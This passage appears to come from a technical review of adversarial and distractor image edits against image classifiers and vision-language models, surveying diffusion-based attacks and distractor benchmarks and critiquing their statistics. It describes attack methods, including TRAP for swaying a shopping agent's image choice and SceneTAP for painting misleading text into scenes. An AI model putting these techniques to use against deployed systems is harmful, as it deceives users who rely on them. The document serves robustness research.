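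DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. This tends to erase fine adversarial patterns but should preserve larger edits, such as added snow. With DiffPure in front of Swin-L, accuracy was 55.18% under attack, compared with 81.40% on clean images. That is a loss of about 26 points, down from about 77 without the defence, so much of the original effect seems to lie in fine detail that the instruction didn't ask for. However, an attack that took the defence into account still lowered the accuracy of the related model Swin-B from 80.0% to 20.5% in a smaller test with 200 images.

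The headline figure for transfer also needs correcting. Images made against Swin-L left a ResNet-18 with 17.42% accuracy, which Liu and colleagues report as a black-box success rate of 82.58%. That rate counts every wrong answer as a success, but the ordinary ResNet-18 already misclassified 30% of the clean photographs, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 47%. A strict count would drop those images from both the numerator and the denominator.

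The argument that the edited image keeps its original label relies on the wording of the instruction and the LPIPS limit. However, the editor may not follow the instruction, and a small edit can change the correct label while staying within the limit.

### ScoreAdv

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps AdvDiff's two guidance terms and adds an optional reference photograph, which it protects more in some places than in others. AdvDiff has no reference photograph, and Instruct2Attack keeps the edit close to its photograph only on average over the image. ScoreAdv sets the protection with a saliency map m, whose values range from 0 to 1 and are highest where the classifier finds evidence for the correct class. To compute m, the method masks the photograph with each of the classifier's internal activation maps in turn and measures how strongly the classifier still recognises the class. It then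 sums the activation maps, giving more weight to those that left the class more strongly recognised.

At every denoising step, ScoreAdv blends the adversarial sample with the reference photograph. It uses the same blending rule that Li and colleagues used to keep an animal and replace its background, except that the mask, m, is soft and comes from the classifier. With the ScoreCAM map described above, ScoreAdv had a success rate of 97.6% against ResNet-50 and an FID of 44.9, compared with 92.6% and 56.8 with an older gradient-based map.

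Huang and Tang tested their method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten classifiers. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled the other nine classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, ranging from 40.1% for ViT-B to 65.3% for the small Mixer model. In the same tests, AdvDiff had a success rate of 92.1% against ResNet-50 and a transfer rate of 49.7%, so Huang and Tang's method transferred only slightly better. Huang and Tang reported an average LPIPS distance of 0.124 and an FID of 44.9. This FID isn't comparable with the 16.2 that Dai and colleagues reported for AdvDiff, because the two studies used different generators and image sets.

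The saliency map comes closer to protecting evidence than anything else in these classifier attacks, but it protects only the evidence that one classifier uses for one label. If the label is "bus", the map might cover the windows and wheels and give little weight to the route number, which doesn't affect the label. To preserve the answer to "Which route is this bus on?", the protected area would have to depend on the question.

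Huang and Tang report no human ratings, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. They also attacked face recognition, aiming to make a recogniser match the generated face to a chosen person. On the LFW face dataset, images made against one recogniser fooled two others in 83.9% and 97.5% of cases, while the best competing methods reached 26.3% and 24.0%. The three recognisers may share a weakness that only this attack exploits, or the faces may have come to look like the chosen person, in which case the match would be partly correct. A few dozen people comparing the pictures could have shown whether the faces did look like the chosen person.

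### Adversary preference alignment

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, start from a conflict between the attacker's two goals, fooling the model and keeping the picture looking like its source. An optimiser that maximises a weighted sum of the two can raise the first term by lowering the second. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking, a term for when an optimiser scores well without doing what its designer intended. The latent space makes the problem worse, because a small change to the starting noise can change what the picture shows.

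They therefore separate the goals into two stages. The first deals only with similarity, training a small set of extra weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) on the source image alone so that the denoiser reproduces this image well even from disturbed noise. In effect, the model memorises the image before the attack starts. The original weights stay frozen, and the training loss is the usual one for diffusion, the squared error of the noise prediction.

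The second stage finds the starting noise for the source image by inversion, then searches near that noise for a version of the image that fools a surrogate classifier. The attack relies on transfer, so only the surrogate has to be white-box. The search uses the gradient of the surrogate's loss on the finished image with respect to the starting noise, combined with a second signal that acts within each late denoising step, as in AdvDiff. Computing the gradient exactly requires backpropagating through every denoising step, so the method either recomputes intermediate results to save memory or uses an approximation that skips the steps.

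To guide the attack during the diffusion steps, Jiang and colleagues give the classifier the denoiser's current estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy image. They blend this estimate with the source image, giving the source more weight while the estimate is still poor. They also average the gradient over these intermediate estimates, with random resizing and brightness changes, to keep the attack from relying on quirks of the surrogate classifier. They report that the resulting attack transfers better than earlier ones and keeps the image visually consistent with the source.

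Memorising the whole source image preserves far more than a class label does, including the background, the number of objects and the writing on signs. A question might concern any of these. But the training loss is averaged over the latent grid, so the model could reproduce a route number badly with almost no increase in the loss. The first stage makes an answer-changing edit less likely but does not rule it out, and the second stage will make such an edit if it increases the surrogate's loss.

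### What changes when the target is a VLM

None of these four methods takes a question as input. Each holds fixed something that is easier to specify:

| Method | Starts from | What the search changes | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | random noise and a class label | denoising steps and starting noise | the class label |
| Instruct2Attack | a photograph and an instruction | strength of the two conditions | the class label, within an LPIPS limit |
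| ScoreAdv | noise, a class label and an optional photograph | denoising steps and starting noise | the class label and the salient parts of the photograph |
| Adversary preference alignment | a photograph | starting noise and denoising steps | similarity to the photograph |

In principle, the extension to VLMs needs only a new loss. If the model's weights are available, J can be the negative log-probability of the correct answer, word piece by word piece:

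J = −Σₖ log p(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, x′, q)

Here x′ is the edited image, q the question and aₖ the k-th piece of the answer. The loss now includes the question, so the gradient points towards changes that make this particular answer less probable. The most direct way to lower the probability of "38" as the route number is to alter the digits, so optimising this loss favours changing exactly the part of the picture that has to stay the same. Optimising a classifier attack likewise favours changing the object it should preserve, but a large object is harder to replace within a similarity limit than two digits.

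Attacks on closed VLMs usually ignore the question and use a surrogate such as CLIP to increase the edited image's similarity to a target caption or image. They succeed when the VLM describes the target instead of the source image. AdvDiffVLM (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early diffusion method of this kind. It combines the gradients of several surrogate encoders to steer the denoising, and uses a saliency mask to spread the target's features across the image.

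If a VLM describes the target when shown an image altered with bounded noise, it has clearly made an error, since nobody can see the target in the picture. With diffusion, the error is less clear. Suppose the source shows an empty lawn and the target caption is "a dog on a lawn". The most natural picture that CLIP matches to this caption contains a dog. If the denoiser turns the adversarial change into a faint but recognisable dog in the grass, a VLM that mentions the dog has described the picture correctly. Hiding the target from people while keeping it detectable by an encoder works against the naturalness that diffusion is meant to provide. The model's reply therefore has to be checked against the edited picture, because a match with the target caption doesn't show that the reply is wrong.

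TRAP, a 2025 method by Kang, Yeon and Singh, changes the task as well as the loss. It targets a VLM-based agent that has to pick one image from several candidates, as a shopping assistant might pick a product photo. The attack optimises an image's embedding towards attractive features and decodes it with a diffusion model. It succeeds if the agent picks the resulting image. Such a choice often has no correct answer. If the edited photo shows a shinier kettle, the user may prefer it too. TRAP measures how easily someone can sway an agent's preference, which is a reasonable security concern, but without a correct answer its successes can't count as adversarial edits in the strict sense. They would count if the task had a correct answer that the edit didn't change, such as the kettle with the largest stated capacity.

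### When the attacker sees only a decision

A surrogate doesn't help if it differs too much from the target, and some targets only accept or reject an input. AdvDiffEdit (2026) addresses targets of this kind. Their verdicts provide no useful gradient, because almost every small change to the input leaves the verdict unchanged. Jiang and colleagues use a surrogate's graded loss instead of the target's verdict because a reward of 1 or 0 makes the optimisation much harder.

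A search can make progress using only verdicts by comparing whole pictures. Decision-based attacks often begin with a large change that already produces the wrong verdict, then reduce it, keeping each reduction that leaves the verdict wrong. The verdict replaces J, and the shrinking distance from the source replaces the penalty D. Every comparison requires a query, so any report of such an attack should give the number of queries alongside the success rate.

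An attacker gets the same single bit from a VLM when a script marks its answers as right or wrong. Reducing the edit step by step does not necessarily preserve the true answer, because that depends on which parts of the edit are removed first. Suppose the edit to the bus image replaces the street with a beach and the 3 with an 8. A search that minimises the distance from the source will restore the street, because that removes thousands of changed pixels and the script still marks the reply "88" as wrong. It will keep the 8, because restoring the 3 would bring back the reply the script accepts. The final picture differs from the source in a few hundred pixels, and the model reads it correctly even though the script marks its reply as wrong.

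## Distractors added by written instruction

An optimiser that receives only the target model's loss or verdict can't tell a misleading addition from a changed answer. Someone who plans the edit in words at least has a chance to. In this method, a language model reads the item and writes an edit instruction, and an image editor carries it out:

e = L(I, q, a)

I′ = E(I, e)

L is the planner (a language model that can read images), e is the instruction, and E is the editor. The target model appears in neither line, so the method needs no gradients or queries, and one set of edited pictures can test any number of models. The planner also receives the question and the answer, so it can avoid changing the evidence for the answer. For the photograph of the bus on route 38, the instruction could be to add a poster with a large 83 to a nearby wall and leave the bus unchanged. But the planner may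 be wrong about what is irrelevant to the question.

### One change to a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, developed a forerunner of this method for image classifiers, with captions in place of instructions. It works in three steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model rewrites the caption and changes one thing only, which can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a painting instead of a photograph, for example).
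3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a new picture that matches the new caption and otherwise stays close to the photograph.

The second step used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on 600 rewritten captions from GPT-3.5. In the third step, LANCE inverts the photograph to noise and tunes the embedding of the empty prompt until the original caption reproduces the original picture. It then generates an image from the new caption, reusing some of the attention maps from the original run to preserve the layout. One automatic filter discards rewrites that affect the word for the labelled class. Another uses CLIP to check that the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption.

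Because each picture differs from its source in one named respect, a wrong prediction points to a possible cause. For instance, a ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but not behind schnauzers. Across 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise from context, the edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.9% to 74.0% and CLIP's from 56.3% to 48.3%. Replacing a random word in the caption lowered accuracy less, by 1.0 points for ResNet-50 and 6.1 for CLIP. Regenerating the photographs from their original captions changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Background changes affected the classifiers' confidence most.

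Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If 5% of all the edited pictures no longer showed the labelled object, that alone would account for about 0.05 × 79.9 = 4 of the 5.8 points ResNet-50 lost. But 5% of 50 is only two or three pictures, so the true share could be well below or above 5%. In one known failure, for the class "space bar", the planner turned a typewriter into a stapler.

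Protecting one word in the caption isn't enough for a VLM, because the question it is given can depend on details the caption leaves out. For example, a question might be about the bus's route number when the caption is only "a red bus on a city street".

### A trap for each question

Sun and colleagues give the planner the whole item. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, starts from 800 items in MathVision and MathVista, two collections of mathematics problems with figures, and MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects. Human annotators first made 100 edits and recorded what each one added, why it didn't affect the answer and how it might mislead a model. GPT-5.5 summarised these examples in a small library. For each remaining item, it then described the picture, retrieved three relevant examples as demonstrations, and wrote an instruction that specified the distractor's content,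 position and style. OpenAI's image editor GPT-Image2 made the new picture. After human review, 506 items remained.

The prompt for GPT-5.5 specifies a "dead-end distractor". The planner must first solve the problem, list the facts that the solution depends on and treat them as protected. It then looks for an annotation that is true, is not used in any correct solution and has the same type as the answer, such as an angle for a question about an angle. Finally, it constructs a trap, which is a wrong line of reasoning that uses the annotation and ends in a specific wrong answer. The prompt lists the trap as optional but also instructs the planner to choose another annotation if no specific wrong answer results, so most of the distractors are presumably traps.

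In one of the examples in the prompt, three circles with radii 3, 2 and 1 touch one another, and the question asks for the area of the triangle between their centres. The sides are 5, 4 and 3, so the area is 6. The distractor is an angle of 30° at the centre of the largest circle, between two radii that don't point towards the other centres. Someone who takes it for an angle of the triangle gets

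½ · 5 · 4 · sin 30° = 5

The annotation is true, and a careful viewer can see that it has nothing to do with the triangle. Another example is less clearly irrelevant. The question asks which of several groups of kittens fits a description, and the distractor is a thick red oval, labeled "Five Cats", around a wrong option. That group contains five cats, as the description requires, but fails the rest of the description. People use red rings to mark what matters, and bright red is the default style in the prompt. An edit like this tests whether a model can resist a misleading hint, which is a narrower skill than ignoring clutter in an ordinary photograph.

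True annotations can also be closely related to the question. One published item shows a chart of a night's sleep and asks how many complete sleep cycles it contains. The editor added red arrows and the label "5 REM periods". Six of the eight open models answered 5, which the benchmark counts as wrong; the other two gave the reference answer, 4. A sleep cycle normally includes one period of REM sleep, so relying on the label isn't careless. The planner was supposed to avoid anything used to work out the answer, but it chose a label that many people would use that way.

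### Reasoning models and their base models

Sun and colleagues tested whether models trained to reason at length are easier to distract. They compared five such models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model all five derive from, and also compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The last column gives relative robustness, which is accuracy on edited pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones.

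| Model | Clean (%) | Edited (%) | Fall (points) | Relative robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 92.1 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 90.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 88.1 |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 85.2 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 85.6 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct (base) | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 98.6 |
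| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 95.6 |

Every reasoning model lost more than its base model. Of the 506 items, each worth about 0.2 points, Qwen3-VL-Instruct lost a net six, Qwen3-VL-Thinking a net 20 and OpenVLThinker a net 65.

To test whether reasoning models are more fragile in general, Sun and colleagues also degraded pictures in 20 ordinary ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, none of which adds anything to read or count. On the same 506 items, the reasoning models were slightly more robust to this damage than their base models, by 1.3 points of relative robustness on average, but 5.0 points less robust to distractors. Individual answers showed the same pattern. Among items that a model got right on the clean picture, the share it still got right after the editor added a distractor was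 5.9 points higher for the base models than for the reasoning models, but under ordinary damage it was 0.3 points lower.

Five of the six pairs behind these averages share a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the six comparisons aren't independent. In the sixth pair, Qwen3-VL-Thinking was less robust than Qwen3-VL-Instruct by 2.0 points under ordinary damage and by 3.3 under distraction, which is a weak contrast. The evidence that reasoning training brings a separate weakness to distractors therefore comes mostly from models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

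The items also seem easier than their sources. Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.0% on the 506 clean pictures, compared with 25.3% on MathVision, 52.7% on MMMU and about 70% on MathVista. Harder problems might give a different result, since distractors can't lower a model's accuracy on problems it already gets wrong.

The low overlap between the errors of base and reasoning models suggests that broken items, where the edit changed the correct answer, did not cause most of the errors. Models that read the picture properly would tend to be marked wrong on such items, so base and reasoning models would fail on the same ones. But they shared only about a quarter of the errors that either made after the edits, compared with 38% under ordinary damage. Broken items could still account for some of the shared errors.

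### Wrong answers that mention the distractor

To find out how distractors cause errors, Sun and colleagues counted how often each model's output mentioned them. All ten models mentioned the distractor much more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of wrong answers and 9.1% of correct ones. The corresponding figures were 67.7% and 32.2% for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, and 33.8% and 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers conclude that distractors enter the models' reasoning and lead to wrong answers.

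The results fit that account but don't establish it, because many of these answers would have been wrong without the distractor. Qwen3-VL-Instruct gave 42 wrong answers that mention the distractor (8.3% of the items), but it answered only six fewer items correctly than it did with the clean pictures. For the distractor to have caused all 42 errors, the edits would also have had to correct at least 36 errors that the model made on the clean pictures. In many of these cases, the model more likely couldn't solve the problem anyway and described everything in the picture, including the new annotation.

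The models that mention distractors most often are not the ones that lose the most accuracy. Qwen3-VL-Instruct mentioned them in 37.5% of its outputs and lost 1.2 points, while Vision-R1 mentioned them in 19.0%, the same rate as its base model, and lost 11.1 points.

Whether a model mentions a distractor can reveal little about whether the distractor misled it, as a published item with three waves shows. The question asks which wave has the highest amplitude. The correct answer is A, but the editor labelled wave C "highest frequency". Four of the eight open models chose C. In the published excerpts, R1-OneVision discusses frequency, states that it should look at the height of the waves instead, and then chooses C. Qwen2.5-VL also chooses C, without mentioning frequency. Qwen3-VL-Thinking mentions the label, explains why it doesn't matter and correctly chooses A.

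A sharper test would use the trap answer that GPT-5.5 already recorded for each edit, and compare how often a model gives exactly that answer for the edited picture and for the clean one. A rise in trap answers would be much stronger evidence of the distractor's influence than a mention of it is.

### Kind, number and size

Bae and colleagues designed their benchmark, Idis, to vary the distractor while the main object stays the same. The part that uses an image editor starts from 4,050 ImageNet-9 photographs, which show a single prominent object from one of nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle or fish. The question is always which of the nine categories best describes the main object. Each photograph comes back in twelve edited versions, with one to four distractors of one of three kinds:

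- aligned distractors go with the object's own class, like a birdcage next to a bird;
- conflicting distractors go with another class, like a birdcage next to a vehicle;
- irrelevant distractors go with none of the nine, like an umbrella or a television.

GPT-5 suggested objects for each class rather than for each photograph, and people picked four. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image then received a fixed instruction to add them without changing or covering the main object. After human checks, the benchmark has 48,600 edited photographs of this type. Because each photograph appears in all twelve versions, differences in results between kinds or numbers of distractors can't come from differences in the underlying photographs.

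Bae and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with seven to nine billion parameters. Conflicting objects lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy fell further as more were added. Aligned objects did little or no harm. Irrelevant objects also left accuracy roughly level, whether there was one or four. For this task, the harm evidently comes from objects that suggest another answer on the list, not from clutter itself.

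The clean photographs are 224 × 224 pixels and the edited ones are 1,024 × 1,024. In a separate test by Bae and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-Thinking was more accurate at higher resolution, up to a point. The comparison with the clean photographs may therefore understate how much the edits reduce accuracy, but comparisons between edited versions don't have this problem.

The researchers could not precisely control the size of objects added with Gemini, so they tested the effect of size by pasting cut-out objects into the photographs at three sizes. As the objects went from small to large, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.0% for Qwen3-VL-Thinking and from 92.9% to 88.3% for R1-OneVision. The other two models lost 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points.

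Part of the effect of size may come from the phrase "main object" in the question. The phrase is clear for the original photographs, which show only one object. When a large tyre is added next to a small sea creature, a careful viewer could reasonably call the tyre the main object and choose "vehicle", the closest category on the list. In one published example, Qwen3-VL-Thinking correctly identified a ray as a fish in the clean photograph. After a tyre was added, the model misidentified the ray as a sea slug, described the tyre as more prominent and answered "vehicle". The error came from misidentifying the animal and from a debatable reading of the question, as well as from the tyre's association with vehicles.

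### Longer reasoning and blocked attention

Irrelevant sentences in a question tend to lengthen a text-only model's reasoning and lower its accuracy. Bae and colleagues found that distractor objects in a picture lower accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. They sampled 64 answers per picture from Qwen3-VL-Thinking, and the average length was 397 tokens with one distractor, 379 with two, 371 with three and 361 with four. This decline is small compared with the standard deviation of 122 tokens among answers to the same picture.

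They also sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and plotted accuracy against length. Longer answers were less accurate with or without added objects, and adding objects lowered accuracy at every length. If long reasoning amplified the effect of a distractor, as Sun and colleagues suggest, the gap should widen as answers get longer, but the curves in Idis show little sign of that.

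Irrelevant text in the question had a different effect from distractors in the image. On mathematics problems, the average reasoning grew from 2,558 words with one irrelevant sentence to 3,181 with four. Sentences in the reasoning that mention the irrelevant text accounted for 553 of the 623 extra words (89%), though a stricter count that includes only phrases gives 41%. Bae and colleagues hypothesize that a model can copy text from the question into its reasoning and return to it there, whereas it reads a picture roughly once. They support this with attention measurements on one model.

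To trace how the objects affect the answer, they had a language model extract every visual attribute from the reasoning and assign it to a class. They then computed

r = (attributes that belong to distractors) / (all attributes)

For Qwen3-VL-Thinking with conflicting objects, accuracy was above 97% when r was below 0.2 and close to zero when r exceeded 0.5. This is also a correlation, so they added an intervention. They let the model write its complete reasoning, then blocked its attention to certain words in every layer as it wrote the final answer. Accuracy rose when they blocked the words for distractor attributes and fell when they blocked the words for the main object's attributes.

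This is better evidence of cause than a count of mentions, because the experimenters changed one thing and the answer changed. It is less conclusive because the blocked words can include class names. The extraction rules count class names as attributes, so if the reasoning concludes "so it must be a vehicle", the word "vehicle" is counted in r as a distractor attribute. A high r then partly reflects the wrong answer itself, and blocking the word partly hides a conclusion the model has already reached. Leaving class names out of the blocked set would show whether words such as "tyre" and "kennel" have an effect of their own. Bae and colleagues also point out that blocking stops only direct attention, and information about the distractor may already have spread to other words.

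### Unrelated pictures

The earliest of these benchmarks for VLMs mostly adds whole pictures instead of editing the original. In *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Instruct2Attack group) built I-ScienceQA from school science questions. They added an unrelated generated picture, such as a landscape or a piece of abstract art, to 2,000 questions that had no picture. For another 2,000 questions with a picture, they mostly placed a stock photograph next to it. Only 100 items contain an edited original, in which a diffusion model painted a flying object or a sitting pet into a blank area. The remaining 4,000 items have the distraction in the text.

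Side-by-side placement leaves every pixel of the evidence intact, so it is easy to argue that the correct answer stays the same. It is also a mild test, since the model can recognise the second photograph as a separate picture and ignore it. *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, a later version of the work by Liu, Chen and colleagues, reports that most models lost between 0.3 and 4.6 points with the photographs alongside. When an unrelated picture was added to a text-only question, GPT-4o lost 0.5 points, InternVL2-8B lost 1.0, and the smallest InternVL2, with one billion parameters, lost 5.9. InternVL2 had ScienceQA in its training data, as Liu and colleagues note, so its high scores may partly reflect memorisation.

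Distraction can't explain some of the results. With a stock photograph next to the original, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 78.15% to 84.75%, and two reasoning models, MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker, gained 6.6 and 6.2 points. An unrelated photograph contains nothing that would help with the question, and gains this large over 2,000 items are unlikely to be due to chance. Something else must have changed between the two conditions, possibly the size of the image or the format of the replies, which matters because the scoring accepts only exact matches.

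Two other models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B, scored the same with and without the added picture, to the hundredth of a point. Adding a picture to a distracting text didn't change their scores either. Either the picture had no effect on the models or it never reached them. Unrelated pictures can affect Qwen2-VL, since its score on a second benchmark, made from photographs of everyday scenes, fell from 67.19% to 56.99% when a picture was added alongside the original.

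Results on the second benchmark, I-RealWorldQA, also reversed one of the main findings. On the science questions, misleading or irrelevant text generally did more harm than pictures. On the everyday scenes, inserted text lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 5.1 points and an inserted picture lowered it by 10.2, while LLaVA's score fell by 2.1 and 8.6. Science questions often give most of the necessary information in words, whereas a question about a street scene depends on the photograph, so a second photograph distracts from the evidence needed to answer it.

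### Text that fits the scene

Distractor words usually look pasted onto a picture. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner to make them fit the scene. Given the picture, the question and the correct answer, the planner picks a plausible wrong answer to add as text. A segmentation tool divides the picture into numbered regions, and the planner chooses one where text would look natural, such as a sign or a wall. It then writes a prompt for TextDiffuser, a diffusion model specialised in rendering text, which draws the words into that region.

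Two preliminary experiments guided the design. In the first, Cao and colleagues took 100 questions that LLaVA-1.5-13B had answered correctly and added one of four kinds of text to the centre of the picture. For a question about what is on someone's left wrist, the word might be "Jessica", which fits neither the question nor the scene; "bench", which names something in the scene; "tattoo", which could answer the question; or "bracelet", which fits both. Words that fit both misled the model most often, and words that fit neither least often. In the second experiment, they moved a wrong word across two pictures in steps of 10 pixels and found that it worked best near the object the question was about. For example, "gray" pushed the model towards the wrong colour more when it was written close to a white towel than when it was written elsewhere.

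The inserted text is a relevant distractor because it names a wrong answer to the question. An attack counts as successful only if the model gives that answer, which is stricter than counting every wrong answer and ties the error more closely to the edit. GPT-4o still gave the wrong answers when some of the generated text was printed, placed in real scenes and photographed again.

Cao and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and effect. Text that has to fit a real surface with the right lighting and perspective can't always go where it would mislead most. Realism can also make a test item less valid. A viewer can dismiss the word "gray" floating over a towel, but the same word on a sewn-in label could be the name of the colour.

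### Prompts as a defence

Telling a model what to look at should help if distraction is a failure to select the right evidence. Bae and colleagues tried a prompt that asks the model to identify the main object first, reason only from that object's features, and not assume that the most dominant object is the main one. The prompt raised accuracy on Idis by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Its last instruction also clarifies what "main object" means, so some of this small gain may come from a clearer question.

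On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds sometimes appear over water and water birds over land, they report a larger gain of 1.8 to 4.0 points, but only for birds on the wrong background. Over all the photographs, the gain was between 0.1 and 1.0 points, and two of the four models did worse on birds in their usual surroundings. A background is often useful evidence, so a model that disregards it avoids some errors but makes others.

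Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they added an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 63.30% to 73.80% on questions with an added picture, while the 7B version fell from 83.10% to 81.35%. The smaller model had also scored 63.30% without the added picture, so its gain can't be a recovery from distraction, and the longer prompt must have helped it with the questions themselves. Any test of a defence therefore needs to apply the same prompt to the clean pictures.

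### Base models, tasks and types of distractor

The studies agree most on what kind of content does harm. In Idis it is an object that points to another category on the list, and in *SceneTAP* it is a word that could answer the question. Among the misleading texts in I-ScienceQA, it is a contradictory hint, which lowered VL-Rethinker's accuracy more than twice as much as an irrelevant one did. Distract-Bench can't add to this comparison because nearly all its distractors are designed to mislead and none are harmless.

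The ranking doesn't hold for every task. In the mathematical part of Idis, where the researchers pasted extra figures beside the diagram instead of using a generative editor, irrelevant tables did more damage than geometric figures of the wrong type. Bae and colleagues think the tables may confuse models because they are so unusual in a geometry problem. "Irrelevant" also means something different there, since a model could use the numbers from a table in its calculation, whereas a television in a bird photograph suggests none of the nine answers.

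The base model matters at least as much as reasoning training. Qwen3-VL-Thinking lost less accuracy on Distract-Bench than Qwen2.5-VL, which had no reasoning training. R1-OneVision, which is derived from Qwen2.5-VL, was among the weakest models on Distract-Bench. In the Idis test of object size, it was the least accurate of the four models and lost the most accuracy.

The studies conflict on whether reasoning training makes models more vulnerable to distractors. Distract-Bench and I-ScienceQA both tested MM-Eureka and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Distract-Bench, MM-Eureka lost 9.7 points and the base model 6.3. In I-ScienceQA, MM-Eureka did no worse than the base model under any of the four types of distraction. It lost 1.1 points against the base model's 2.3 with an added picture, 6.7 against 7.0 with an added hint, and 1.7 against 3.1 with text inserted into an existing hint. Both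 gained 6.6 points with a stock photograph alongside. Idis can't resolve the conflict because all its main models are reasoning models. The results probably differ because the distractors do. A false step in a geometry problem can mislead only a model that works through the steps, while a landscape photograph next to a science question contains nothing that a long chain of reasoning could use.

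## Technical constraints that protect the answer

An editing model may not follow an instruction to leave the evidence for the answer alone, so benchmark builders can also limit what an edit can change. Their options, from the weakest guarantee about the answer to the strongest, are to word the instruction carefully, mask the regions the answer depends on, paste in new content with a program, or edit a structured description of the picture and render it again. The stronger methods need more information about the picture or suit only certain kinds of picture.

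### Wording

Bae and colleagues told the editor not to "modify or obscure" the main object in the Idis photographs, and the instruction mostly worked. Human checks for faults such as a missing or covered main object led to 367 regenerations across 48,600 edited photographs (0.76%). But these photographs are an easy case, because the question asks only for the object's broad class. In a photograph of a dog, the editor could change the collar or even the breed without changing the correct answer.

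The wording of an edit prompt protects the answer less well when the answer is a precise shape. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) edited chest X-rays to find weaknesses in medical image models. In one test, the reference answer was the outline of the lungs, and the edit was meant to add fluid inside them without moving the outline. They compared LANCE, the caption-based method from Prabhu and colleagues, which uses no mask, with their own method, also called RadEdit, which applied the prompt only within the lungs. A segmentation model then traced the lungs. The overlap between its tracing and the original outline, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 95.5 for unedited images, 80.1 after LANCE and 93.9 after RadEdit. Both methods used the same prompt, so most of the gap between them probably comes from lungs that LANCE had moved or reshaped.

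### What a mask guarantees

Let M be 1 on the pixels to protect and 0 elsewhere. A strictly enforced mask guarantees that

M ⊙ I′ = M ⊙ I

Keeping the protected pixels unchanged guarantees the same answer only if those pixels determine the answer regardless of what the rest of the image shows. The question "Which route is this bus on?" nearly meets this condition. If the mask protects the whole bus, the editor can replace the street with a beach, and only adding a second bus would make the question ambiguous.

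Counts don't meet the condition, because the answer "three mugs on the table" also implies that there is no fourth. If the mask covers only the three original mugs, the editor can add another one without changing any protected pixels. Protecting the count with a mask alone would require masking the whole table. Comparisons fail for the same reason, since a new tower in the background can become the tallest building.

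For spatial relations, masking both objects keeps them in place, but the editor can still add another object of the same kind and make it unclear which one the question refers to, as in the street-lamp case. Some relations also depend on a third object. If the question is which of two cars is closer to the junction, the editor can change the answer by moving the junction.

Lu and colleagues combine a mask with further rules in VICO. Their photographs come from ZwZ, a dataset that marks the region each answer depends on. SAM3, a segmentation model, divides the photograph into objects, and every object that overlaps the marked region becomes a protected target. The VLM that plans the edits may change only the rest of the picture, for example by adding clutter or altering other objects. The question and answer stay the same. The pipeline discards an edit if its mask overlaps a target. The rules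 also exclude three kinds of edit that a mask would allow:

- adding an object of the category that the question counts;
- changing a spatial relation that involves a target;
- adding anything that makes the original answer ambiguous.

These are the right exclusions, but a program can't enforce them by comparing masks. Lu and colleagues state that none of their rules requires a judge, yet someone or something has to look at the edited picture to decide whether a new object could pass for a sculpture, and they describe no component that does this. For counts, running the segmentation model again and rejecting the picture if the number of mugs has changed would partly solve the problem. That should catch a fourth mug on the table, but the model might or might not count a mug on a poster.

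### Separate masks for changing and keeping

An editor can also remove evidence because that evidence often appeared alongside the thing being edited in its training data. If most of the rainy streets in that data contained umbrellas, for example, an instruction to remove the rain might also remove the umbrellas.

Pérez-García and colleagues faced this problem with pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In CANDID-PTX, the X-ray dataset they used, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. They wanted more such images to test whether a pneumothorax detector was detecting drains instead. But when they used LANCE to remove the pneumothorax, it could remove the drain too.

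A single mask around the pneumothorax offers two poor choices. If everything outside it must stay fixed, the edit can end abruptly at the edge of the mask and leave a visible border. If everything outside may change, the drain may disappear. RadEdit therefore uses an edit mask for the region to change and a keep mask for the region to preserve. At each denoising step, it combines two noise predictions:

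ε = m_edit ⊙ ε_guided + (1 − m_edit) ⊙ ε_free

The prompt strongly steers the prediction ε_guided, while ε_free is the prediction without a prompt. The sampler uses ε to compute the next, less noisy image, then restores the region under the keep mask from the original X-ray. Li and colleagues used the same blending rule to keep an animal while replacing its background.

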